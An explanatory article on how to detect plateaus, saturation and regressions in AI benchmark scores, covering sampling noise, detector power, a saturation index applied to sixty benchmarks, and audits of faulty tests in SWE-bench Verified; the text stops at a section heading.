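# Detecting plateaus, saturation and regressions in AI benchmark scores over time

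## What a series of benchmark scores records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. ImageNet, one of the best known, is a dataset of over 14 million images, and a system's score depends on how many it identifies correctly. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, outside testers run the same tasks again, and leaderboards collect the results. Because the tasks stay the same, people also arrange the scores by date and treat the series as a record of progress.

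People who track a series of benchmark scores look for plateaus, saturation and regressions. A plateau is a period when scores do not rise by more than noise, whatever the cause. Saturation occurs when the best systems all score near the highest attainable score, so the benchmark no longer separates them. A regression is a real fall in performance, either of a newer model against an older one or of a single model against its own past. This differs from the statistical term "regression", which refers to fitting curves. Some of the monitoring is done automatically by a detector, a statistical rule applied to a series of scores that raises an alarm when some condition holds.

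A plateau in benchmark scores is easy to find but hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) gives an example from the AI Index, a survey that compares each year's best score on a benchmark with the previous year's. The top ImageNet score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Vanessa Parli, a member of the survey's steering committee, interpreted this as saturation. She may well be right, but the scores would be the same if image classifiers had stalled below what a perfect system could score. Telling these two explanations apart requires knowing how much scores vary by chance and how high a perfect system could score.

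### Three kinds of series

The trends a chart can show also depend on which scores it plots. The most common line is the running best, which is the highest score that any system has reached so far. This line can show a plateau but not a regression, because it can never fall. If every developer released worse models for a year, it would go flat.

The running best score can also rise by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, solved 23.9% on average, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. If someone had entered all ten runs on a leaderboard, the running best would have ended at 26.4% with no change in the agent. A better agent with a true average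 of 25.5% would then usually fail to set a record, and the chart would show a plateau despite real improvement.

A second kind of chart follows successive versions of one developer's model. Here scores can fall, which may mean that the newer model is worse than the older one at these tasks. Scores can also plateau, but only for that developer, since others may still be improving. The analyst partly decides what counts as one version. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, treats releases with the same name but different dates as separate versions, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each release, it takes the highest score across settings such as thinking effort. Someone who plotted scores from default settings instead could get a different line from the same models.

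Another kind of series comes from repeatedly testing one served model, which a provider runs on its own machines and customers reach over the internet. A tester sends it the same tasks every day or week. The model nominally stays the same, so a flat line is expected and is not evidence of a plateau in AI progress. The series can show a regression in the service, for instance after the provider changes its software.

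A score can fall between two runs even when the recorded settings are identical. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a test of one setup on twenty games in August 2026 and nine repeats in September with the same recorded settings. The ten scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. The August score, 53.56, was the second highest and was 5.03 points above the average of all ten. A tester who had only that score and one typical September score would have seen a drop of about five points. The researchers could not rule out hidden changes by the provider, and people who test a served model from outside usually cannot.

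None of these lines can establish saturation on its own, because saturation concerns several top systems on the same date. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is an example. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists the top three scores as of September 2026 as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, so first and third place are about one and a half questions apart. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

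In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically alike and near its ceiling, the highest score a perfect system could get. If the top systems are alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is in stagnation. They also turn the closeness of the top scores into a saturation index. A plateau therefore describes scores over a stretch of time, while stagnation and saturation describe the top of a leaderboard at one moment. A benchmark can be in stagnation without a plateau if, for example, five developers have similar scores well below the ceiling and are all improving. Scores can also plateau without stagnation, as when one system stays ten points ahead of the rest for two years while nobody improves.

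### How far chance moves a score

A score on 500 questions is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. What one would like to know is the model's average over that pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and that average, and for questions marked simply right or wrong it is

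$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* the number of questions. A model that gets 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which here means from 76.5% to 83.5%. To halve the error, a tester needs four times as many questions.

The difference between two models' scores includes the noise in both. If each model scores around 80% on its own set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the gap must be about 5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers often announce smaller gains.

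Testers can detect smaller differences between two models when both have answered the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so comparing the models question by question (a paired comparison) removes much of the noise that comes from which questions were chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For two models scoring near 50%, the detectable gap is 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. If the tester also averages over many answers to each problem, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

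The formula can also understate the standard error. It assumes that the questions are independent, but in reading tests several questions are often about the same passage. When Miller allowed for this on the reading benchmark DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The formula combines two kinds of chance, and the distinction matters a good deal for series over time. Wang calls them prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because the same model gives different answers to the same question on different occasions. Data noise comes from which questions the test includes. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the two-question difference is weak evidence that the second model is better at that sort of question, because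 the choice of questions alone moves a score by about 5 points.

The relevant noise depends on what the series is used for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed questions, the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide. Someone who monitors a served model for regressions uses the same questions each time, so data noise does not affect the comparison. In the SWE-bench experiment, an agent built on the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points at that level, while the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The smaller figure is the right one for judging whether the agent has changed on these 500 problems, but not for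 judging whether it is better at software work in general.

### What else moves a score

Prediction noise is hard to eliminate. Language models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero should remove this randomness, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points, because rounding and the way servers group requests slightly alter the arithmetic. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same 93 tokens (word fragments) both times and then phrased its next step differently. One run searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it.

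For each of the twelve agent configurations in that experiment, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, reports steadier scores, with almost 90% of results varying by less than 1 point over three runs. The standard deviation reached 4.2 points on its noisiest benchmark, which had only 100 questions.

Averaging over runs reduces this noise but doesn't correct for a change in the harness, the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools and limits. A new harness shifts every later score in the same direction, which looks on a chart like a sudden gain or loss in ability. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts an open model also affects its score, because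 some hosts cut answers short or return errors, and the score drops if the tester marks those as failures.

The computing resources available to an agent, such as memory, can change its benchmark score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a command line. The company's engineers varied only these resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The score was 6 points higher under the loosest limits than under the tightest, partly because there were fewer crashes. Beyond about three times the recommended resources, agents also began to succeed with heavy tools that they could not have run before, which in effect made the test easier. The engineers advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

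A test may also change while keeping the same name. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page records an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all tiers. A line connecting scores from before and after that date joins results on two different tests, and Epoch treats the versions as separate benchmarks.

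Smaller edits are easier to miss. The older log, on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, has a November 2025 entry allowing 2% of the problems in a run to fail for technical reasons. Epoch judged that this is usually well within the standard error. That is reasonable for one score, but a small shift that affects every later score does not average out. Sometimes the set of questions shrinks without a new version. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble.

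### False alarms and power

Because the scores move this much, any detector will make two kinds of mistakes. One is a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing has changed. Testers usually set the threshold so that a single comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of comparisons. A monitor that checks a model every week for a year makes 52 comparisons, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

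A detector can also miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it raises an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred. Suppose a new agent is 2 points better than the old one on SWE-bench Verified, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the ten-run experiment. With one run of each agent, the difference in scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the comparison finds a significant improvement only about 16% of the time.

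More runs make small improvements easier to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. Lowering the permitted rate of false alarms from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of runs needed for the 2-point improvement from 9 to 20. Some detectors get more out of the same data by adding up small falls over many tests instead of judging each test alone.

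Test sets have the same limits as runs. Miller estimates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. For a test with 198 questions and one answer per question, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 13.2 points. Collecting ten answers per question reduces it to 7.5 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, cites earlier work showing that many standard language test sets lack the statistical power to detect gains of the size that papers claim on them.

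Failing to find a rise therefore does not prove that there was none. If the two agents are run once each and the new one scores half a point higher, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.7. The improvement is not statistically significant, but the result is also compatible with a true improvement of 4 points. Anyone who claims a plateau has to name the smallest rise that would matter and show that the interval excludes it, which people who say AI progress has stopped seldom do. With 36 runs of each agent and a measured difference of zero, the data would rule out a rise of more than about 0.7 points on those problems.

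### Steady growth that looks like a plateau

Suppose now that the noise were gone. A flat line could still mislead, because a score is not proportional to ability. A model far too weak for a test scores near the bottom whether it is slightly or hopelessly too weak, and something similar holds at the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation with an S-shaped logistic curve, with the model's ability, the test's difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Their basic version runs from 0% to 100%. They note that real tests may start higher and stop lower, which leads to a slightly more general form:

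$$\text{score} = g + \frac{c-g}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *x* is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. The floor *g* is the score from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. The ceiling *c* is below 100% when some questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors, so a ceiling of about 94% is realistic.

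Suppose a test has *g* = 0 and *c* = 0.94, and ability starts at *x* = 0 and rises by 1 each year. The fourth column of the table gives the ability an analyst would infer by wrongly assuming a ceiling of 100%. In the last column, ability stops rising after year 2.

| Year | True ability *x* | Score | *x* inferred with a 100% ceiling | Score if *x* stops at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47% | −0.1 | 47% |
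| 1 | 1 | 69% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 83% | 1.6 | 83% |
| 3 | 3 | 90% | 2.1 | 83% |
| 4 | 4 | 92% | 2.5 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 93% | 2.6 | 83% |

Ability grows as much in the fifth year as in the first, but the score rises by 22 points in the first year and by only 1 in the fifth, so a reader who looked only at the scores would report a plateau. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of the 1-point rise is about 1.6 points, and an unpaired comparison would detect the rise roughly one time in ten.

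Converting scores back into ability can remedy this, but only with the right ceiling. If the analyst assumes a ceiling of 100% instead of 94%, the inferred gains shrink from 0.9 in the first year to less than 0.2 in the last, falsely suggesting a slowdown. Epoch AI corrects for this before combining benchmarks by rescaling scores so that guessing counts as zero and the highest possible score, given the known error rate, counts as one. This correction cannot restore information the test didn't collect. With a ceiling of 94%, scores of 92% and 93% correspond to abilities of about 3.8 and 4.5, so one percentage point of noise shifts the estimate by most of a year's growth.

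Scores can also stay flat at the bottom of a benchmark's range while models improve. Ho and colleagues point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. A flat stretch early in a benchmark's history may therefore hide as much improvement as one at the end.

In a true plateau, *x* stops rising, as in the last column. The score stays at 83%, well below the ceiling, so the test can still register a gain. If growth had continued, the score would have reached 90% in year 3, and a 500-question test would detect a rise of that size nearly nine times in ten. A flat line at 83% is therefore fairly good evidence of a plateau in the ability that the test measures. If ability had stopped at *x* = 4, the scores would be 92% and 92%, compared with 92% and 93% under steady growth, and no one could tell the two cases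 apart using this benchmark.

All of this depends on the value of *c*. If faulty items had put the ceiling at 83%, the flat line in the last column would be saturation, and ability might have kept rising without the scores showing it. Akhtar and colleagues concede that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart, because reliable estimates of the ceiling and the noise are rarely available. An analyst can check the items by hand or give the same models a harder test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares GPQA saturated and reports one such harder test, in which models were given the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and its instruction manual, and had to find the step where each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%, close to the steepest part of the curve.

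## Sixty language-model benchmarks: telling saturation from stagnation

An analyst comparing dozens of benchmarks cannot audit the questions in each one, so Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index to use only the top scores on a leaderboard and the number of questions in the test. They applied it to 60 text-only language-model benchmarks and presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

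They call a benchmark saturated when both its top models are statistically alike and its best score is near the ceiling. They leave out human performance because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can still separate models that have all passed the human level.

### Calculating the index

The index compares the best score on the leaderboard, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. The first step replaces the number of questions *n* with a smaller "effective" number, *n*^α, where α is 0.5 by default. A test of 1,000 questions then counts as about 32 questions, and a test of 2,500 counts as 50. The aim is to keep the size of the test from dominating the result. The standard error of the gap between the two models is

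$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

The next steps express the gap in standard errors, *R*, and turn it into the index, *S*:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

*S* is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values of *S* into five bins, and the last column of the table gives the corresponding gap for each bin.

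| Saturation | *S* | Gap between first and fifth model, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

If the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth scores 89%, the two products under the root are 0.0736 and 0.0979, which add up to 0.1715. Dividing by 31.6 and taking the root gives a standard error of 7.4 points. The 3-point gap is then 0.41 standard errors (*R*), so *S* is 0.85 and saturation is "high". Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary formula for a standard error, in which all 1,000 questions count. The standard error then shrinks to 1.3 points, *R* rises to 2.29 and *S* drops to 0.005, which is "very low".

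The paper also has a yes-or-no test, which treats the top models as statistically alike if the gap is below 1.96 standard errors. That threshold corresponds to an *S* of about 0.02, so across most of the "low" bin the top models still count as statistically alike. The test gives an odd result for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark of 2,500 questions, where the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart, or 1.23 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues say the benchmark retains strong discriminative power, although by their own test its top five models are indistinguishable.

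### How much depends on α

Sampling theory gives no reason to prefer 0.5 as the value of α, so it matters how much the results depend on that choice. The paper publishes the inputs for five benchmarks, so readers can recalculate the index for those five with the ordinary standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | *S*, α = 0.5 | *S*, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
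| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

The order of the benchmarks is the same either way, but all five change bins. MATH-500 goes from "very high" to "low", and LiveCodeBench from "high" to "very low". In these five cases the index's ranking is more reliable than its labels, and a headline such as "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends on the labels.

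A low α does make the index less sensitive to bad data. One of the paper's example rows lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. The benchmark's top five scores at the time ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. With α = 0.5, *S* is 0.80 for 564 questions and 0.88 for 198, both of which are "high". With α = 1, the same mistake would lower *S* from 0.16 to 0.005.

### Five equally good models

α = 1 would also work badly for a less obvious reason. Suppose five models are equally good and their scores differ only by independent noise. The highest and lowest scores will still be some way apart, because they are the luckiest and unluckiest of the five. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, a reference table for quality control, gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of five normal draws as 2.326 standard deviations. The standard error of a difference between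 two scores is √2, or 1.414, times that of a single score. The expected *R* is therefore 2.326 / 1.414 = 1.64, which with α = 1 gives an *S* of only 0.07, even though the models are equally good.

With the ordinary standard error, five identical models would typically produce a "low" saturation label, and a "high" or "very high" one only about one time in forty. The yes-or-no test would wrongly separate the first model from the fifth about 29% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because the 1.96 threshold is meant for two models chosen in advance, but here the analyst compares the most extreme of ten pairs.

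With α = 0.5 and 1,000 questions, the standard error is 5.6 times as large. The expected *R* for five identical models falls to 0.29 and *S* rises to 0.92, which is appropriately labeled "very high". The inflated error happens to offset the neglected effect of picking extremes, but the size of this offset depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions, *S* for the same five models would be about 0.76.

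Real leaderboards differ from this calculation in two ways. First, the models all answer the same questions, so they share part of their noise. Wang found that on many tests the standard error of a paired difference is about equal to that of a single score, rather than 1.4 times as large. The scores of five equally good models would then be closer together, and with α = 1 the typical *S* would be about 0.26. Second, leaderboards usually list more than five models. If twenty equally good models have independent noise, the top five are all there by luck, and the expected distance from first to fifth is only 1.1 standard errors of a single score, which makes *S* about 0.53. No fixed value of *S* therefore means that the models are equally good.

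Inflating the error can also hide differences between models. On a test of 1,000 questions with scores around 90%, the label stays at "high" or above until the gap exceeds about 4.5 points. A gap of 4 points is three ordinary standard errors, or about four if the tester compares the models question by question, and most statisticians would call that a clear difference. A test designed for the range of several scores would account directly for picking the highest and lowest scores, so the analyst could keep the ordinary standard error.

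### What the sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues began with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They considered only those that appeared in at least five reports. They also added some highly cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. Every benchmark needed clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard. Twenty-three annotators then recorded properties such as when each benchmark was released, how many questions it had and how they were written.

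Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. The sample consisted of popular tests that developers were still reporting, and the researchers acknowledge that it may overrepresent widely adopted benchmarks.

They expected older benchmarks to be more saturated, and in this sample they were, though the trend was not statistically significant. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index in the three age groups, from youngest to oldest, was 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60. If each group held about twenty benchmarks, the 12-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups would have a standard error of about 16 points. The abstract's statement that saturation rates increase with age is therefore true of this sample, but the evidence that it holds for benchmarks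 generally is weak.

Larger test sets had lower saturation, and this was one of the most consistent results. However, some association between size and the index is built in, because the formula includes the number of questions. In the worked example above, increasing the test from 1,000 to 4,000 questions with the same two scores would lower *S* from 0.85 to 0.72. Writing more questions is still sound advice, since a larger test measures small differences better, but the correlation adds little evidence for that advice.

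The other comparisons mostly found no clear effect:

| Property | Benchmarks in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test data | 52 public, 8 private | No meaningful difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Question templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |
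| Documented data problems | 40 with, 20 without | More saturated with problems, but 21 months older on average |

Many benchmark developers keep their questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training. The study includes only eight such private benchmarks, so it would probably miss even a large protective effect of secrecy. If exactly half the private benchmarks and half the others were saturated, the 95% interval for the true difference would extend 37 percentage points either side of zero. Yet in a conference summary, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets first among the things that do not prevent saturation.

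The comparison also doesn't show whether keeping a benchmark private works as intended. Secrecy is meant to ensure that high scores reflect ability rather than memory, but the index doesn't distinguish between the two. A private benchmark will also saturate if models become excellent at it without having memorized the answers.

The source of the questions may matter more. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated than expert-written ones. They were also older, but expert-written benchmarks were less saturated even at comparable ages. Fully synthetic benchmarks also had low saturation, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis that human-written tests would last longer, but most were too recent for a fair comparison.

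Popularity had no clear effect on saturation after the researchers allowed for age. The correlation was 0.22 for citations, which was not significant, and 0.05 for appearances in developers' reports. They interpret this as a sign that cumulative exposure matters, because developers optimise repeatedly against the same test until their models' scores converge. That is plausible, but age is only a rough measure of exposure. Older benchmarks may also be easier, since they date from a time when models were weaker.

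Because these properties overlap, the researchers also fitted a regression model with all of them at once. Age and test-set size again had the most consistent effects, and the model accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. However, a model with so many predictors can fit 60 data points closely without predicting new ones well.

### The missing ceiling

The larger problem is that *S* measures only the first of the two conditions in the definition. It depends on how close together the top models' scores are and does not compare those scores with a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score achieved so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is at the "ceiling" by definition, whether it scores 99% or 30%.

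LiveBench had the highest index of the five published cases, 0.99, with top scores of around 79%. The researchers interpret this as probable stagnation, although their table labels it "very high" saturation. Suppose a new test of 500 questions is so hard that the best model scores 2% and the fifth-best scores 1%. *S* would be 0.93, so a benchmark that models have barely begun to solve would count as very highly saturated.

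For a fixed gap, the index even falls as scores approach 100%, when it should rise. Noise is greatest for scores near 50%, so the same gap is fewer standard errors there and gives a higher *S*. On a test of 1,000 questions, scores of 51.5% and 48.5% give an *S* of 0.94 ("very high"), while scores of 98% and 95% give 0.65 ("moderate").

On GPQA Diamond, for example, the top five scores gave a "high" index when the best was 87.7%. By September 2026, the best score on Vals AI's leaderboard was 95.45%. The two leaderboards may use different setups, but the difference of almost eight points suggests that the benchmark could still register progress when its index was already high.

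Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They write that a cluster of low scores does not mean models have solved the task, and they call this "model-level saturation". A new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, may spread the scores out again. Their conference summary gives the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, as an example of such stagnation. They chose the best observed score so that anyone could apply the method to a public leaderboard without estimating a ceiling separately. They suggest that methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, could provide better estimates.

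Another approach is to report how close models' scores are separately from how much room remains for improvement. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 158 benchmarks, using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. Its discrimination score combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the spread of the middle 80% of scores. Its headroom score is mainly one minus the average score, with stronger models counting for more. ZeroBench and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have discrimination scores of 0.52 and 0.39, but headroom scores of 0.87 and 0.09. The headroom scores show that models are close to the maximum on GSM8K but still score low on ZeroBench.

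This separation helps, but it does not show where the ceiling is. For ordinary accuracy scores, Zhu and colleagues measure the room left below 100%, so questions with wrong answer keys count as room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests can reject correct solutions, so some of the measured room is not real. Their discrimination score also covers all models with reported results, and a benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones long after it has stopped separating the best from each other.

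### A snapshot of a moving leaderboard

The index also describes a leaderboard at one moment, so it cannot show a plateau. The data on benchmark age cannot show one either, because they compare old and new benchmarks at a single date. Ott and colleagues (2022) had tracked scores over time, but without a statistical criterion for saturation.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a measure that an analyst can repeat for any date: the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time. When it approaches zero, the benchmark no longer separates current models. The paper covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. It also fits straight lines and two kinds of S-shaped curve to the best score to date on each benchmark. The upper limit of an S-shaped curve could be used to estimate the benchmark's ceiling. But if models have merely stalled,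 the curve will level off where they stalled, and the analyst will mistake stagnation for saturation. The standard deviation has the same weakness, because it is small whenever models score close together, whether their scores are high or low.

The paper also uses a simpler rule, which counts a benchmark as saturated once scores pass 90%. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, argue against any universal threshold. They regard the closeness of the top scores as the important result of the sixty-benchmark study, and point out that top scores can be close together well below 100%, depending on which models are on the leaderboard and how testers ran them. This is a good objection because the ceiling differs from one benchmark to another.

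Akhtar and colleagues leave to future work the collection of continuous data over time, which would help analysts distinguish genuine saturation from a temporary plateau. This is hard because a benchmark may have several leaderboards with different prompts or scoring rules, and many omit recent models because nobody updates them. If a leaderboard stops adding models, the gaps between its top five stay the same, and so does the index. The researchers want a live index that monitors saturation, but say it would depend on the quality of the leaderboards.

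### When saturation means success

Akhtar and colleagues stress that it may be good news when top models score close to a benchmark's ceiling. If the benchmark is well designed and covers a clearly defined ability, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation becomes a problem when the test is too small or too narrow to detect remaining differences between models, such as in how reliably they handle unusual cases.

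MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, could fit either description. The paper reports a best score of 6.9% in the original 2021 publication and scores between 98.2% and 99.2% for the later top five models. Much of that rise must be real, given how much better language models have become at mathematics. But the annotators also recorded contamination, meaning that test questions had appeared in training data, so some of the last few points may come from memorization.

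Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about an ability only for systems on which someone has validated it. The same score can mean different things for two models optimised in different ways, and on this view saturation is a reason to re-examine what the test measures as well as to write a harder one. For MATH-500, a tester could give the same models newly written problems of equal difficulty. If they still scored 98%, mastery would be the better explanation, and if they dropped to 85%, the old test would have overstated their ability.

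## SWE-bench: a ceiling set by faulty tests

Audits by two groups suggest that the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems described earlier, is somewhere between about 84% and 95%. By June 2026 one model had scored above all of their estimates.

Each problem is an issue, usually a bug report, from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The hidden tests come from the change that originally resolved the issue. The projects' developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that is equally good may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such problems. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three to a problem, and OpenAI discarded any problem that even one of the three seriously objected to. That removed 68.3% of the problems, and the 500 in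 SWE-bench Verified come from the rest.

When the benchmark appeared in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it. Scores then rose quickly. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's published results, lists Claude models at 49.0% in October 2024, 63.7% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May 2025. Over the next nine months they gained only 8.7 points. The best score from any developer rose from 74.9% in August 2025 to 80.9% in November, and remained about the same in February 2026. By then Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 80.9%, 80.8% and 80.6%, so first and third place were one and a half problems apart. Anthropic also reported 81.42% for Opus 4.6 with a modified prompt, so the choice of prompt determined whether it beat Opus 4.5.

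Harness changes affect this series too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade to its harness and token limits in February 2026, after which scores improved significantly. Epoch re-tested key models and now plots only results from the new version by default.

### What the auditors found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

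In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one problem from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem's description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide. The description of one problem from the mathematics library sympy covers one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The last seven had other faults.

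If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models score less than 3 points below that, so this ceiling would explain the plateau.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an earlier Epoch AI audit by Brand and Denain (2025), estimated a higher ceiling of 90% to 95%. They found 85 problems that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, checked 40 by hand, and judged 14 invalid. About 6% of the benchmark is faulty if that rate holds for all the unsolved problems, or 10% if it also holds for problems that only one or two entries had solved. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

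Auditing the problems that strong models fail is efficient because tests that reject correct solutions tend to show up there. A random sample of 100 problems with seven faulty ones would only place the error rate between about 2% and 12%. But the result of even a careful audit depends on what counts as a fault. Brand and Denain, who meant to be strict, rejected 35% of the hard problems they checked, while OpenAI's larger teams rejected 59% of theirs. The two groups also chose their problems differently. OpenAI's 138 problems included some that o3 solved in only some of its 64 runs, so a fault did not always make a problem impossible to solve.

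### Two readings of 88%

Near the top of the scale, it matters a great deal whether 5% or 10% of the problems are faulty. Suppose a model scores 88% on each of two 500-problem tests, one with 25 faulty problems and the other with 50, and no model can pass a faulty problem. The last two rows of the table assume that ability *x* rises by 1 on the logistic curve from the first section, and they use an unpaired comparison of the two scores.

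| | 5% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 95% | 90% |
| Sound problems solved | 440 of 475 (92.6%) | 440 of 450 (97.8%) |
| Sound problems left | 35 | 10 |
| Score after ability rises by 1 | 92.3% | 89.3% |
| Chance of detecting that rise | 63% | 10% |

The 95% interval around a score of 88% runs from 85.2% to 90.8%. On the second test, this interval includes the ceiling, so the model may already be able to solve every sound problem, and we could learn nothing about its ability from a plateau after that point. The model clearly has room to improve on the first test, where a long plateau would be a reason to suspect that progress had slowed. Claude Opus 4.8 got a similar score, 88.6%, on SWE-bench Verified, and Brand and Denain's range covers both cases.

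### Fitting the ceiling to the scores

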